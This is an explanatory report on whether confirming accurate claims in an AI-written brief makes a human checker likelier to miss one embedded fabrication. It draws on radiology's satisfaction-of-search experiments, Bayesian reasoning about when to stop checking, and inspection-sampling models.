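# Does Verifying Accurate Claims Lower Detection of a Single Embedded Fabrication?

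## The question and the radiology finding behind it

AI-written text needs to be checked against sources before anyone relies on it, because large language models, the AI systems that generate text, sometimes produce statements that no source supports. Such a statement can appear on an otherwise accurate page, where most of the names, dates and figures a checker looks up will be correct. The question is whether confirming these accurate statements makes the checker worse at catching the one that is false.

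The suspicion comes from an effect that radiologists have described since the 1960s, called satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. Someone confirming statement after statement in an AI-written document is in only a partly similar position, and a small invented example shows where the similarity fails.

### A brief with 20 claims

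A bank analyst asks an AI system for a one-page brief on a regional grocery chain that wants a loan. The brief contains 20 checkable statements, including the year the chain opened, the number of its stores and its revenue in 2025. Nineteen are accurate, but the fourteenth, that online orders made up 18% of sales, is false. The model produced that number without a source, and the share in the chain's annual report is 11%.

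Each of the 20 statements is a claim, meaning that someone can check it against a source and find it true or false. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives more detailed criteria. It includes numbers, dates, events, roles and attributions, so "the chief executive expects sales to double" is a claim about what she said, whatever later happens to sales. It excludes opinions, advice and unattributed speculation, so a remark that the chain deserves its popularity would not be among the 20.

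The number 20 depends on how sentences are split into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting sentences into ever smaller claims has no clear endpoint. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" yields one claim about each state, and could also yield the claim that California exists. In the grocery brief, "the chain runs 61 stores in three states" could count as one claim or two. We can say that a checker verified 13 claims before reaching the false one only after choosing a splitting rule.

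The online-sales figure is an embedded fabrication, a made-up claim placed among accurate ones in the same text. *HAD* (2025), which classifies the errors of language models, separates two cases that this term covers. A "fact contradiction" conflicts with established knowledge, as 18% conflicts with the 11% in the annual report. A "fact fabrication" has no basis in the real world, but no known fact directly refutes it. If the chain had never published its online share, the analyst would have found no figure to compare with the 18%, and a search can also fail because a true figure is hard to find. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking and language models, reports that made-up content intertwined with accurate information complicates verification and raises the mental workload of human fact-checkers.

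The analyst is the checker, who examines an output before anyone uses it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that many members of the public do something similar when they compare AI output with other online resources. A checker can also be an AI system, like the AI reviewer that checks AI-written drafts in *Counting the Bandages* (2026).

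A claim is verified when the checker has compared it with a source and accepted it as accurate. Accepting the 18% would be a miss by the analyst, and flagging the store count, which is correct, would be a false alarm. False alarms can come from careless handling of context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a man who supports government regulation in a podcast on electric vehicles. If that sentence is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that he opposes regulation in another field may call the claim false, although the original sentence was fine.

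Prevalence is the share of examined items that are wrong. In the grocery brief, it is one claim in 20, or 5%. If the analyst receives 50 such briefs and five of them contain one fabrication each, prevalence is 10% by brief and 0.5% by claim. Specifying the unit matters because low prevalence makes a careless checker look accurate. An analyst who approved the grocery brief unread would be right on 95% of its claims but miss its only error.

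### Satisfaction of search

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, finding target A can make an observer less likely to report target B than if B had been the only one there. Missing B is not evidence of this effect if the reader would have missed it anyway because it is faint or small. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from an explanation that radiologists offered in the 1960s, that the first find leaves the reader "satisfied" with the meaning of the image and the search ends too soon. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, note that about 30 years passed before anyone tested this explanation, and *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990) still described the phenomenon as unstudied in the laboratory. Cognitive scientists now often prefer the label "subsequent search misses",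 which describes the errors without explaining them. According to the online reference Radiopaedia, emergency physicians use the term "premature closure".

*Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later CT scan revealed a mass in her left breast, which also proved to be cancer. When radiologists went back to the original mammogram, they could see an asymmetry on the left that the first reader had missed. One case cannot prove the effect, since nobody knows whether the same reader would have noticed the asymmetry if the right breast had been healthy.

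### A target found and a non-target ruled out

The target of a search is an abnormality for the radiologist and an error for the analyst. The abnormality that sets off satisfaction of search therefore corresponds to a false claim that the analyst has caught, and a verified claim corresponds to healthy tissue that the radiologist has looked at and passed over. Radiologists pass over healthy tissue in every image, whether or not they find an abnormality. Satisfaction of search is the extra harm that comes with finding one, so even a large and well-proven effect would not show what confirming accurate claims does.

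The proposed causes also depend on the reader finding an abnormality. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original explanation and its two main rivals. In the original explanation, the reader's job is to tell abnormal images from normal ones, so the reader can stop after finding one abnormality. This reasoning applies well to finding an error in the brief, because one false figure shows that the brief is unfit to send, but poorly to verifying a claim, because the brief could still contain an error after 13 claims, or even 19, had proved accurate.

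On the perceptual-set account, finding one kind of abnormality makes the reader more alert to that kind and less alert to others. An analyst who has just caught a wrong percentage might start looking for percentages and miss a misattributed quotation, whereas confirming a correct store count gives her no kind of error to look for. On the resource-depletion account, the first find continues to occupy the reader and leaves less attention for the rest of the image. A caught error might do the same to the analyst, who has to note it and perhaps look for the right number, but a verified claim needs no further work.

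If confirming accurate claims does lower detection, then, it probably does so through another mechanism, and the obvious candidate is expectation. All 20 claims have the same author, so each one that holds up is some evidence that the author is reliable, and an analyst who no longer expects an error may compare less carefully. The closest finding in radiology is the prevalence effect, in which readers miss more targets when targets are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives screening mammography as the typical setting, where malignant tumours appear in 1% of cases or fewer and the reader rules out one healthy image after another.

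The fact that one model wrote all the claims also complicates the other half of the analogy. Unlike a nodule on a chest film, which gives no reason to doubt the X-ray machine, a fabricated figure gives the analyst reason to doubt everything else the model wrote. Catching one error might make the analyst more suspicious and better at catching the next, the opposite of satisfaction of search.

The two tasks also differ in practice. An analyst can number her claims and tick them off, but a medical image, as Hollingworth and colleagues observe, does not necessarily consist of separate items. However, the radiologist has the evidence in front of her, while the analyst has to leave the brief and open a source.

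### Three hypotheses

Talk of "satisfaction of search" in the checking of AI output can run together three different claims about what goes wrong.

Hypothesis (a) is that finding one error makes checkers more likely to miss another, which is satisfaction of search applied to text. The grocery brief cannot test this as it stands because it has only one error. Someone would have to add a second, such as a wrong founding year, and compare how often checkers catch the 18% with and without it. A false alarm could also take the place of the second error. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that satisfaction of search is especially dangerous in radiology when the first find is a false positive and the missed one is malignant. An analyst who wrongly flags the store count and thinks she has found the problem could miss the 18% in the same way.

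Hypothesis (b) is that confirming accurate claims makes a checker more likely to miss a later error that she does reach. Under this hypothesis, an analyst who has verified 13 claims is less likely to catch an error in claim 14 than if that claim had come first. But by then she has also been working longer, and *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) lists fatigue as a separate contributor to missed findings. A drop in detection down the page is therefore not enough to establish hypothesis (b). The 13 confirmations would have to reduce detection more than an equal stretch of work that taught her nothing about the author.

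Some automatic checkers should be immune to this effect by design. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a common approach, "decompose-then-verify", in which software splits a text into claims and judges each independently. If the verdict on claim 13 isn't used to judge claim 14, a run of accurate claims can't make the software less likely to catch a fabrication that follows. An AI reviewer that checks the whole brief in one session lacks this protection.

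Hypothesis (c) is that checkers stop before they reach the error. Suppose the analyst checks the 20 claims in order and quits after 12, before she reaches the false figure. Her exhaustiveness, the share of the available items that she inspects, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The hypothesis doesn't specify why checkers stop. Finding an error, a long run of accurate claims, or an unrelated meeting could each make a checker stop. Stopping counts as premature only if further checking would still have been worth the time and effort.

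### Four steps to catching an error

To catch the 18%, the analyst has to reach the claim, compare it with a source, recognise the mismatch and report it. The chance of a catch is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the steps before it succeeded:

P(catch) = P(reach) × P(compare) × P(recognise) × P(report)

A checker who succeeds nine times in ten at every step catches only about 66% of errors. The miss rate alone doesn't show which step failed. Suppose one analyst always stops after 12 of a brief's 20 claims but catches every error she reaches. Another opens a source for all 20 but recognises only 60% of the mismatches. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in the brief, both catch 60% of errors. They need different remedies, because the first stops too early and the second fails to recognise errors in claims she has checked.

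Radiologists classify misses in a similar way, by whether and how long the reader looked at the lesion. In Taylor's account, the reader never looks at it, looks too briefly to recognise it as abnormal, or looks long enough but either fails to recognise it or "actively dismisses the finding". These classes match the steps of checking fairly well, with one gap.

| Step | How it fails in the grocery brief | Radiology's class of miss | Hypotheses concerned |
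|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the claim | The analyst stops after claim 12 | Never looked at | (c); also (a), if a find ends the search |
| Compare it with a source | She reads "18%", finds it plausible and opens nothing | No exact counterpart | (b); also (a) |
| Recognise the mismatch | She opens the annual report, skims the table and does not register the 11% | Looked at but not recognised | (b); also (a) |
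| Report it | She sees both numbers and decides that the model must define online sales differently | Recognised but dismissed | (b); also (a) |

A radiologist who looks at a lesion is already looking at the evidence, but an analyst can read claim 14 slowly, twice, without checking it. Time spent on a claim is therefore a weaker sign that the evidence was examined than time spent on a lesion.

Even in radiology, gaze time separates the classes imperfectly. Brunyé and colleagues report that some researchers separated failed recognition from a failed decision at 600 milliseconds and others at 1,000, and that a long look can mean uncertainty as easily as recognition. Adamo and colleagues add that different abnormalities need different viewing times, so a single cut-off will misclassify some misses. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* uses a coarser division that doesn't depend on gaze time.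 An error is perceptual if the radiologist didn't identify the abnormality, and cognitive if the radiologist identified it but failed to understand or report its significance.

For text, a record of which sources the analyst opened for each claim would show whether she got as far as comparing the claim with its source, but not whether she overlooked the 11% or explained it away. To find that out, someone has to ask her or have her write down what she finds for each claim as she goes.

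## When it makes sense to stop checking: the theory

An analyst has stopped too early if further checking would have been sensible, which depends on what she should conclude as one claim after another proves accurate. Two reasonable beliefs about how errors get into the brief lead to opposite conclusions.

### Spot checks

Suppose the grocery brief contains one fabrication and the analyst has time to check ten of its 20 claims, which she picks at random. The fabrication is among her ten with probability 10/20. If she catches nine in ten of the false claims she checks, she catches this one with probability 0.9 × 10/20, or 45%. In general, checking k of N claims with a detection rate of d per claim catches a single fabrication with probability

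P(catch) = dk/N

Here k/N is the chance that she checks the false claim, and d is the chance that she then compares it with the source, recognises the error and reports it. Of her 55% chance of missing the false claim, 50 points come from not picking it and five from picking it but failing to catch it. Checking the same number of claims with perfect care would raise her catch rate from 45% to 50%, while checking all 20 with her usual care would raise it to 90%.

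The formula holds only if the analyst chooses claims at random. An analyst who always checks the first ten claims will never catch an error in claim 14, and one who picks the claims that look suspicious will beat 45% only if fabrications tend to look suspicious. If the brief has two fabrications, a random check of ten claims has a 71% chance of catching at least one but still catches only 45% of them on average, so spot checks are better at showing that a brief has a problem than at finding every fabrication in it.

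### What to infer from a run of accurate claims

In practice the analyst doesn't know whether the brief contains a fabrication. Suppose she never misses a mismatch and has found the first 15 claims accurate. Should she worry more or less about the last five?

She might start by believing that the model gets each claim wrong with the same unknown probability p. The Beta(1,9) distribution, which has a density of 9(1 − p)^8 and a mean of 10%, is a convenient way to represent her uncertainty about p. Someone who started out thinking every error rate was equally likely and then saw eight accurate claims would have these beliefs. For a given p, the last five claims are all accurate with probability (1 − p)^5. Averaging this over her beliefs about p gives 9/14, so she initially puts the chance of at least one error in the last five at 5/14, or 36%.

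Finding fifteen accurate claims multiplies the density by (1 − p)^15, which turns Beta(1,9) into Beta(1,24). The chance of an error in the last five claims falls to 1 − 24/29 = 5/29, or 17%, and the chance that claim 16 is wrong falls from 10% to 4%. An analyst who starts with this belief about the unknown error rate is right to relax somewhat.

Now suppose she believes instead that there is a 50% chance of exactly one fabrication, equally likely to be any of the 20 claims, and otherwise no error at all. Each claim starts with a risk of 2.5%. If there is a fabrication, it lies outside the first 15 claims with probability 5/20, so Bayes' rule gives

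P(fabrication, given 15 accurate claims) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

The total risk has fallen from 50% to 20%, but it is now spread over only five claims, so the risk for each has risen from 2.5% to 4%. If the analyst believes that at most one claim is false, she should be more careful with claim 16 than she was with claim 1.

| Accurate claims so far | Risk for next claim: unknown rate | Risk for next claim: 50% chance of one error | Risk for next claim: certainty of one error | Chance of any error left: unknown rate | Chance of any error left: 50% chance of one error |
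|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3% | 10% | 34% | 33% |
| 15 | 4% | 4% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 19 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

The one-error calculation follows *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994), which describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. As the person opens empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. One student solved the problem by adding two imaginary drawers for "somewhere else". We can likewise add 20 imaginary places for "no fabrication" to the brief's 20 claims, which makes 40 equally likely places. Once the analyst has ruled out 15 claims, each of the remaining 25 places has a 4% chance.

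Few people see this unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems of this kind. Only 12 got the direction of both changes right, and none got the numbers right. Two-thirds of the answers treated either the overall chance or the chance per place as fixed. In a later group of 54 students, a drawing of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped 18 get the right numbers, but none of the 54 then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus. These puzzles stated the probabilities, so the results don't show how people check documents, but they give little reason to trust a checker's intuition about how much risk remains.

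Certainty that there is one fabrication is the extreme case. Falk and colleagues illustrate it with Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl and smashes them in turn. Each empty bust leaves him just as sure that there is a pearl, so he has more reason to expect it in the next one. In the brief, the same certainty would raise the probability that the next claim is fabricated from 5% at the start to 20% after 15 accurate claims and 100% after 19. A participant in an experiment who has been told that a text contains exactly one planted error is in the same position. Accurate claims should make her more alert, so her behaviour is a poor guide to that of an analyst who hasn't been told this.

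If the analyst knows the error rate exactly, finding accurate claims should not change her view of the rest. A model that errs independently on 5% of claims will err on claim 16 with probability 5%, whatever she found in the first 15. The statistician Alexander Mood proved the equivalent result for factory inspection in 1943. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) explains that the number of defects in a sample and the number in the rest of the batch are independent if the process has a fixed error rate, but dependent if the batch has a known total number of defects. A sample still carries information about the whole batch, because it is part of the batch. Barnett was replying to an article that took Mood's result to mean otherwise. Finding the first 15 claims accurate cuts the expected number of errors in the brief from 1 to 0.25, although each of the last five claims still has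 a 5% chance of being wrong.

The industrial engineers Case and Keats compared five prior beliefs about defects and found that sampling is useless under the binomial one, which assumes a fixed error rate. Real processes rarely have a fixed error rate. A simulation study, *The applicability of acceptance sampling with respect to process stability and control* (1994), found that defects in the sample and in the rest of the batch are typically correlated when something occasionally disturbs production. It also found that calculations that assume the process stays in one state throughout each batch overstate this correlation if the state can change partway through.

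In the grocery brief, a language model may be reliable while it restates the annual report and unreliable once it needs a figure that the report lacks. If so, fifteen accurate claims from the report are weak evidence about a sixteenth that is not in it, and the fall from 36% to 17% is too reassuring. The unknown-rate belief still seems closer to ordinary AI output than the one-error belief, because nothing limits a model to one fabrication per page. However, it works best when the claims are of the same kind.

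All these updates also assume that the analyst never misses a mismatch. If she catches 90% of mismatches, the one-error belief leaves a total risk of about 25% after 15 apparently accurate claims, including a chance of nearly 6% that she has already accepted the fabrication. Confirming a claim without opening its source provides no evidence that it is accurate. If hypothesis (b) is right and confirming claims makes her less careful, later confirmations are weaker evidence than earlier ones, and she will be overconfident if she counts them all equally.

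### How long to keep looking

Whether a 4% risk justifies another check depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a missed error would do. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, describes a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed for factories. Under this rule, a factory should inspect every item if the error rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and inspect none if it is lower. The rule is all-or-nothing because, at a fixed and known error rate, every inspection has the same expected value, and the result of one doesn't change whether the next is worthwhile.

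Puntel doubts that factories can often use the rule. Estimating the error rate accurately takes a good deal of inspection before anyone can decide whether to inspect, and the rate may change afterwards. The cost of a missed defect is also hard to estimate, and an unsure analyst may be tempted to overestimate it, so inspecting everything becomes the habit. The same objections apply to AI output.

*Counting the Bandages*, a paper of October 2026 by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, drops the idea that every check is worth the same. His checker doesn't tick off a list. She looks through a draft for V minutes for a defect that may be anywhere, and the chance that she finds it, if it is there, is

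s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect. This is the detection law that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It describes steady looking by someone who never gets a better idea of where the target is. If κ is five minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the defect in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within 15. Each further five minutes removes 63% of whatever chance of a miss remains, so returns diminish quickly.

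Let q be the probability that the draft has a defect, R the minutes it takes to repair a defect she finds, and c the minutes it costs someone later if she doesn't. A find saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking finds a defect with a probability of roughly q/κ, so checking pays only if q exceeds the break-even rate

q† = κ/(c − R)

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed defect loses ten hours. The break-even rate q† is then 5/590, or about 0.85% of drafts. If the share of defective drafts, q, is above that, the checker should continue until another minute of checking is expected to save exactly one minute, which gives an optimal time of κ ln(q/q†). That is 12.3 minutes if 10% of drafts are defective and less than one minute if 1% are.

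A checker who follows this rule and knows the true error rate lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts in both cases, because she gives the better drafts correspondingly less attention. A better model saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below q†, where she stops checking. Making checking easier does improve accuracy, because a smaller κ lowers q†.

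Now suppose she believes that the model is m times more reliable than it is. As long as she still checks a little, she spends κ ln m fewer minutes checking and lets m times as many defects through. The extra defects cost κ(m − 1) minutes on average, so her net loss per draft is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

If the true error rate is 10% and a checker believes it is 1% (m = 10), she saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but defects get through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. She loses an average of 45 minutes per draft to the additional defects, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she under-trusted the model by the same factor, she would lose only seven minutes. Lijo reports that an AI reviewer given too low an error rate was also faster and worse.

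If a run of accurate claims raises a checker's confidence more than the evidence justifies, she will stop checking too soon. She could then miss a later fabrication even if she examined every claim she reached as carefully as the first.

### How many clean audits justify not checking

A user can skip checking only if the model's error rate is below the break-even rate, and she can estimate that error rate only from drafts that someone has checked. If the true rate is q, the chance that k independent audits all find no errors is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest error rate consistent with k clean audits at 95% confidence. When q is small, this bound is close to 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

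In Lijo's example, ruling out error rates above the break-even rate of 0.85% takes 352 audits, all clean and all on the same kind of task. Auditors who catch only 90% of defects would need about 390. By the same calculation, the analyst's 13 accurate claims rule out only error rates above 21% per claim, and even 20 would rule out only those above 14%. The Beta calculation gave a much lower risk because it began with an average error rate of 10%. Much of someone's confidence after one clean brief must therefore come from what she believed beforehand.

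### What the search model assumes

Lijo's exact formulas rest on five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one defect that matters.
- Detection follows Koopman's law.
- Repaired drafts are sound.
- The checker minimises total expected minutes, including the later cost of missed defects.
- She commits to a checking time in advance and doesn't stop at the first defect.

Without Koopman's law, the optimal checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of defective drafts that get through changes with the model's quality. A weaker result on over-trust still holds for any detection curve. A checker who over-trusts the model never spends more time checking than a well-informed one, and lets through at least as many defects. In 11 of the 12 comparisons that Lijo ran with other curves, she spent strictly less time and let through strictly more defects.

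If the checker can stop as soon as she finds a defect, she should otherwise continue until the probability that the draft still contains one falls to q†. Defects then get through in 0.84% of all drafts when 2% are defective, 0.77% when 10% are, and 0.60% when 30% are. The rate is slightly higher for drafts from better models because fewer searches find a defect.

Three limits of the model matter more for this report's hypotheses. It allows at most one defect per draft, so it cannot represent satisfaction of search. It treats κ as constant, but under hypothesis (b) κ would grow as accurate claims accumulate. It also assumes, following Koopman, that the search never runs out of places to look, which suits someone who rereads a page and waits for something to look wrong. An analyst who compares all 20 claims with their sources has nothing left to check, so dk/N describes her work better.

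### When stopping is premature

For a checker who works claim by claim, the costs and the beliefs combine into one test. Let t be the minutes it takes to check the next claim and p the chance that it is false, given everything she has found so far. Checking it pays if

p × d × (c − R) > t

She stops too early if this still holds for the next claim, or on average over some longer stretch of the remaining claims. The longer stretch matters under the one-error belief because the risk per claim rises as she checks. Similarly, Benkert and Letina (2024) show in *Never-ending Search for Innovation* that when at most one of several research projects can succeed, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds.

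Suppose each check takes three minutes, the analyst never misses a mismatch, and a missed error takes up 590 more minutes than a caught one. Checking a claim then saves time on average if the risk that it is wrong is above 0.5%. After 15 accurate claims, that risk is 4% under both beliefs, so stopping would be premature: the last five checks would take 15 minutes and save 118 on average. Under the unknown-rate belief, the analyst would need to see 187 accurate claims in a row before stopping made sense, and the brief has only 20.

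If a missed error takes only an hour more to deal with than a caught one, the threshold is 5%. Under the unknown-rate belief, the risk falls to that level after ten accurate claims, and she can reasonably stop at about that point, despite a 34% chance that the other ten contain an error. She might go slightly further, because finding an error in claim 11 would nearly double the risk for the rest and make them worth checking. Under the one-error belief, she shouldn't start checking at these stakes, because a search that ends when she finds the error would take about 46 minutes on average and save only 30.

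Whether it made sense to stop depends on what the checker had reason to believe at the time, not on whether the unchecked claims turn out to be accurate. An error in claim 14, for example, doesn't prove that stopping after claim 12 was premature. The share of claims checked isn't enough to judge this either, because 60% can be too little for a loan decision and too much for an internal note. Stopping can also suit the analyst but be premature for the bank, because she spends the time on checking while the bank bears most of the cost of a bad loan.

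## When finding one target hides another: experiments on image reading

Hospital records can't show how often radiologists would have missed a second abnormality if the first had been absent, because each patient's image exists in only one version.

### One image in two versions

Kevin Berbaum and colleagues at the University of Iowa avoided this problem in 1990 by making a second version of each image. The original showed the patient's own abnormality, the "native" lesion. They added a simulated nodule, a small round spot, to the copy, well away from the native lesion. Readers saw both versions, and the experimenters scored only their responses to the native lesion. Because that lesion was identical in both, any difference in how well readers detected it had to come from the nodule.

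Berbaum's group measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. They didn't rely on the hit rate alone because a reader can raise hers by reporting every shadow. According to *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, the readers' average area fell significantly when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). The evidence for a fall was weaker when the experimenters pooled all the responses into a single curve (p = 0.08).

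A more dramatic figure comes from a 2000 study of bone X-rays by Ashman and colleagues. Taylor reports that in images with several abnormalities, radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. The study had no matching images with one of the findings removed, so we don't know how often the radiologists would have caught the later findings without the earlier ones present.

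A gap of that size could arise without interference. Suppose every X-ray shows two equally faint fractures, and a reader has a 53% chance of spotting each, whether or not she spots the other. She will find at least one fracture on 78% of the X-rays. On those X-rays, she will find both only 36% of the time, because either fracture can be her first find but only the remaining one can be her second.

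### Did readers stop too soon?

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers on chest X-rays and found that they searched for the same total time whether the image had two lesions, one or none. If readers missed the native lesion because they stopped early, they should have finished sooner when an image contained a nodule. A typical reading lasted 46 seconds, and readers found the nodules after 18 seconds on average and the native lesions after 25.

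Eye movements were also evidence against early stopping. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, recorded where 20 radiologists looked. The radiologists gazed at the native lesions they missed for an average of 7.8 seconds on images with a nodule and 7.45 seconds on images without one, so they had reached the lesions before stopping and had not hurried past them.

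Equal total reading times can hide a change in how readers divide their time, however. A reader who finds a nodule spends part of her 46 seconds examining and reporting it, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. Hollingworth and colleagues raise this objection, and a study of CT scans supports it. A CT scan is a stack of images called slices, so experimenters can time the slices with a nodule separately from the others. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) had 32 radiology residents and fellows read chest scans with and without added nodules. The readers spent about nine seconds longer on the slices where a nodule had been added and about 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, while their total time did not change significantly.

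In a 1995 experiment, Samuel and colleagues gave radiologists at most 30 seconds for each chest X-ray, and the radiologists spent less total time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one. But Adamo and colleagues point out in their review that these readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the result may not apply to readers who can choose when to stop. Early stopping also can't explain most of the misses, because the readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

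On chest X-rays, readers mostly looked at the lesion but failed to recognise or report it, whereas on CT scans they also searched the remaining slices less. The size of the task may explain the difference. A radiologist can look over a whole chest X-ray in 46 seconds, but she has to decide how long to spend on each part of a long stack of CT slices.

### Reluctance to report

A reader can also see a second abnormality and not report it. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the early experiments with digital images. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule did not significantly change how accurately they told other abnormalities from healthy tissue (p = 0.93) or how long they looked (p = 0.58), but it made them more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p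 < 0.001).

The same team then reanalysed the older experiments with modern methods and found this reluctance there too, along with a real loss of accuracy that the 2015 readers did not show. They could not explain why the loss had disappeared, but they suggest that changes in training and practice may have contributed. The CT readers of 2013 resembled the 2015 group. When a nodule was present, they missed more native abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under their ROC curve stayed the same.

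A reluctant reader can still tell a lesion from healthy tissue but wants stronger evidence before she reports one. In the grocery brief, an analyst who has flagged a wrong founding year might notice that the 18% figure doesn't match the annual report but not report it, because she already has something to send back. She would fail at the last of the four steps, reporting, so closer reading would not prevent the miss.

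### Evidence for the three explanations

Radiologists are hard to recruit, so most of the evidence on causes comes from simpler tasks. In 2010 Fleck and colleagues asked young adults with no medical training to find letter Ts among Ls on a screen. Each display contained two Ts, one or none. Some Ts were dark and easy to see, and others were pale. Participants usually found a dark T before a pale one, and they missed the pale T more often when a dark T was also present than when the pale T was the only target. Satisfaction of search therefore doesn't depend on medical images or radiologists' training.

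The best laboratory evidence for the original explanation, early stopping, comes from differences between people. In experiments that Adamo and colleagues review, people who searched for less time after their first find missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for each person's sustained attention, measured in a separate task. Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes asked participants, just after a find, whether they expected another target, and those who tended to expect one searched for longer. But when Cain and colleagues tracked eye movements, they found that people rarely stopped searching immediately after a find. People kept looking at other letters, and they had looked at about half of the second targets they missed. These results are compatible if people keep searching after a find but give up somewhat sooner than they otherwise would.

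Perceptual set is the idea that finding one target makes people look for more like it. The best evidence for it comes from a simulated baggage-screening task with nearly 100 kinds of target. Biggs and colleagues found that people missed fewer second targets when they shared a colour or category with the first, and fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. Yet people still missed some identical targets, which a bias towards similar objects cannot explain. Fleck's participants were also more likely to miss a second T after finding the first when both were pale.

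An experiment by Cain and Mitroff supports resource depletion, the idea that the first find continues to occupy the searcher. When they removed the first target from the screen as soon as a participant clicked on it, participants missed fewer second targets. With Adamo, they also found that people missed the second target more often when their eyes landed on it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first. People also tend to miss the second of two items at about that interval when items flash by in a rapid stream, a lapse that psychologists call the attentional blink. Adamo and colleagues list no experiment that contradicts resource depletion, but they note that it has no stated mechanism, which makes it hard to contradict. The attentional blink is unlikely to matter for someone checking a document, because if each claim takes minutes to look up, a half-second lapse ends long before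 she reaches the next one.

Experiments on fractures give conflicting results. The review describes a study of trauma patients in which the effect was weaker when both fractures were minor than when one was major. *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* reports roughly the opposite. Readers missed subtle fractures more often when the experimenters added minor fractures elsewhere in the body, but not when they added serious fractures of the neck or pelvis. The tests with serious fractures included 12 radiology readers and 17 orthopaedic readers, and neither group showed the effect. This fits poorly with resource depletion, because a serious injury should occupy a reader more than a minor one. However, the comparison is confounded because the serious fractures usually appeared on CT scans and the minor ones on X-rays.

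Adamo and colleagues propose a theory that combines all three explanations. On their account, a searcher holds the first target in mind as a template for what to look for next. The template takes up working memory and steers attention towards similar targets, but it fades with time, so it stops affecting people who search for longer. They describe the theory as largely untested.

### A bias in the early measurements

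Many of the letter experiments measured satisfaction of search in a way that exaggerates it. Researchers took the two-target displays in which a participant found the dark T first, and compared how often she then found the pale T with how often she found a pale T that was alone. This comparison excludes two-target displays in which she found the pale T first, which tend to be the ones where it was easiest to see, but it includes the single-target displays where the pale T was easy to see.

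Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, use a numerical example to show how this can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose people find a pale T 65% of the time and a dark T 90% of the time when each appears alone, and that finding one does not affect finding the other. Suppose also that when they find both, they find the dark T first 80% of the time. Two-target displays should then produce the following results.

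| What the participant finds | Calculation | Share of displays |
|---|---|---|
| Both, dark T first | 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 46.8% |
| Both, pale T first | 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 11.7% |
| Only the dark T | 0.35 × 0.9 | 31.5% |
| Only the pale T | 0.65 × 0.1 | 6.5% |
| Neither | 0.35 × 0.1 | 3.5% |

Participants find the pale T in 65% of all these displays, the same rate as when it appears alone. But the early measure includes only displays in which they found the dark T first or found only the dark T. They find the pale T in 46.8 of those 78.3 cases, or about 60%. The apparent loss of five percentage points comes entirely from how the displays are counted.

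The correction is to compare the observed rate with this 60% and not with 65%. If p is the detection rate for the pale T alone and s is the share of double finds in which the dark T came first, the rate to expect with no effect is

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If people always find the dark T first, s is 1 and the formula gives p, so there is no bias. If they are equally likely to find either T first, s is 0.5 and the expected rate drops to 48%. The bias is therefore largest in experiments where the two targets are about equally easy to find.

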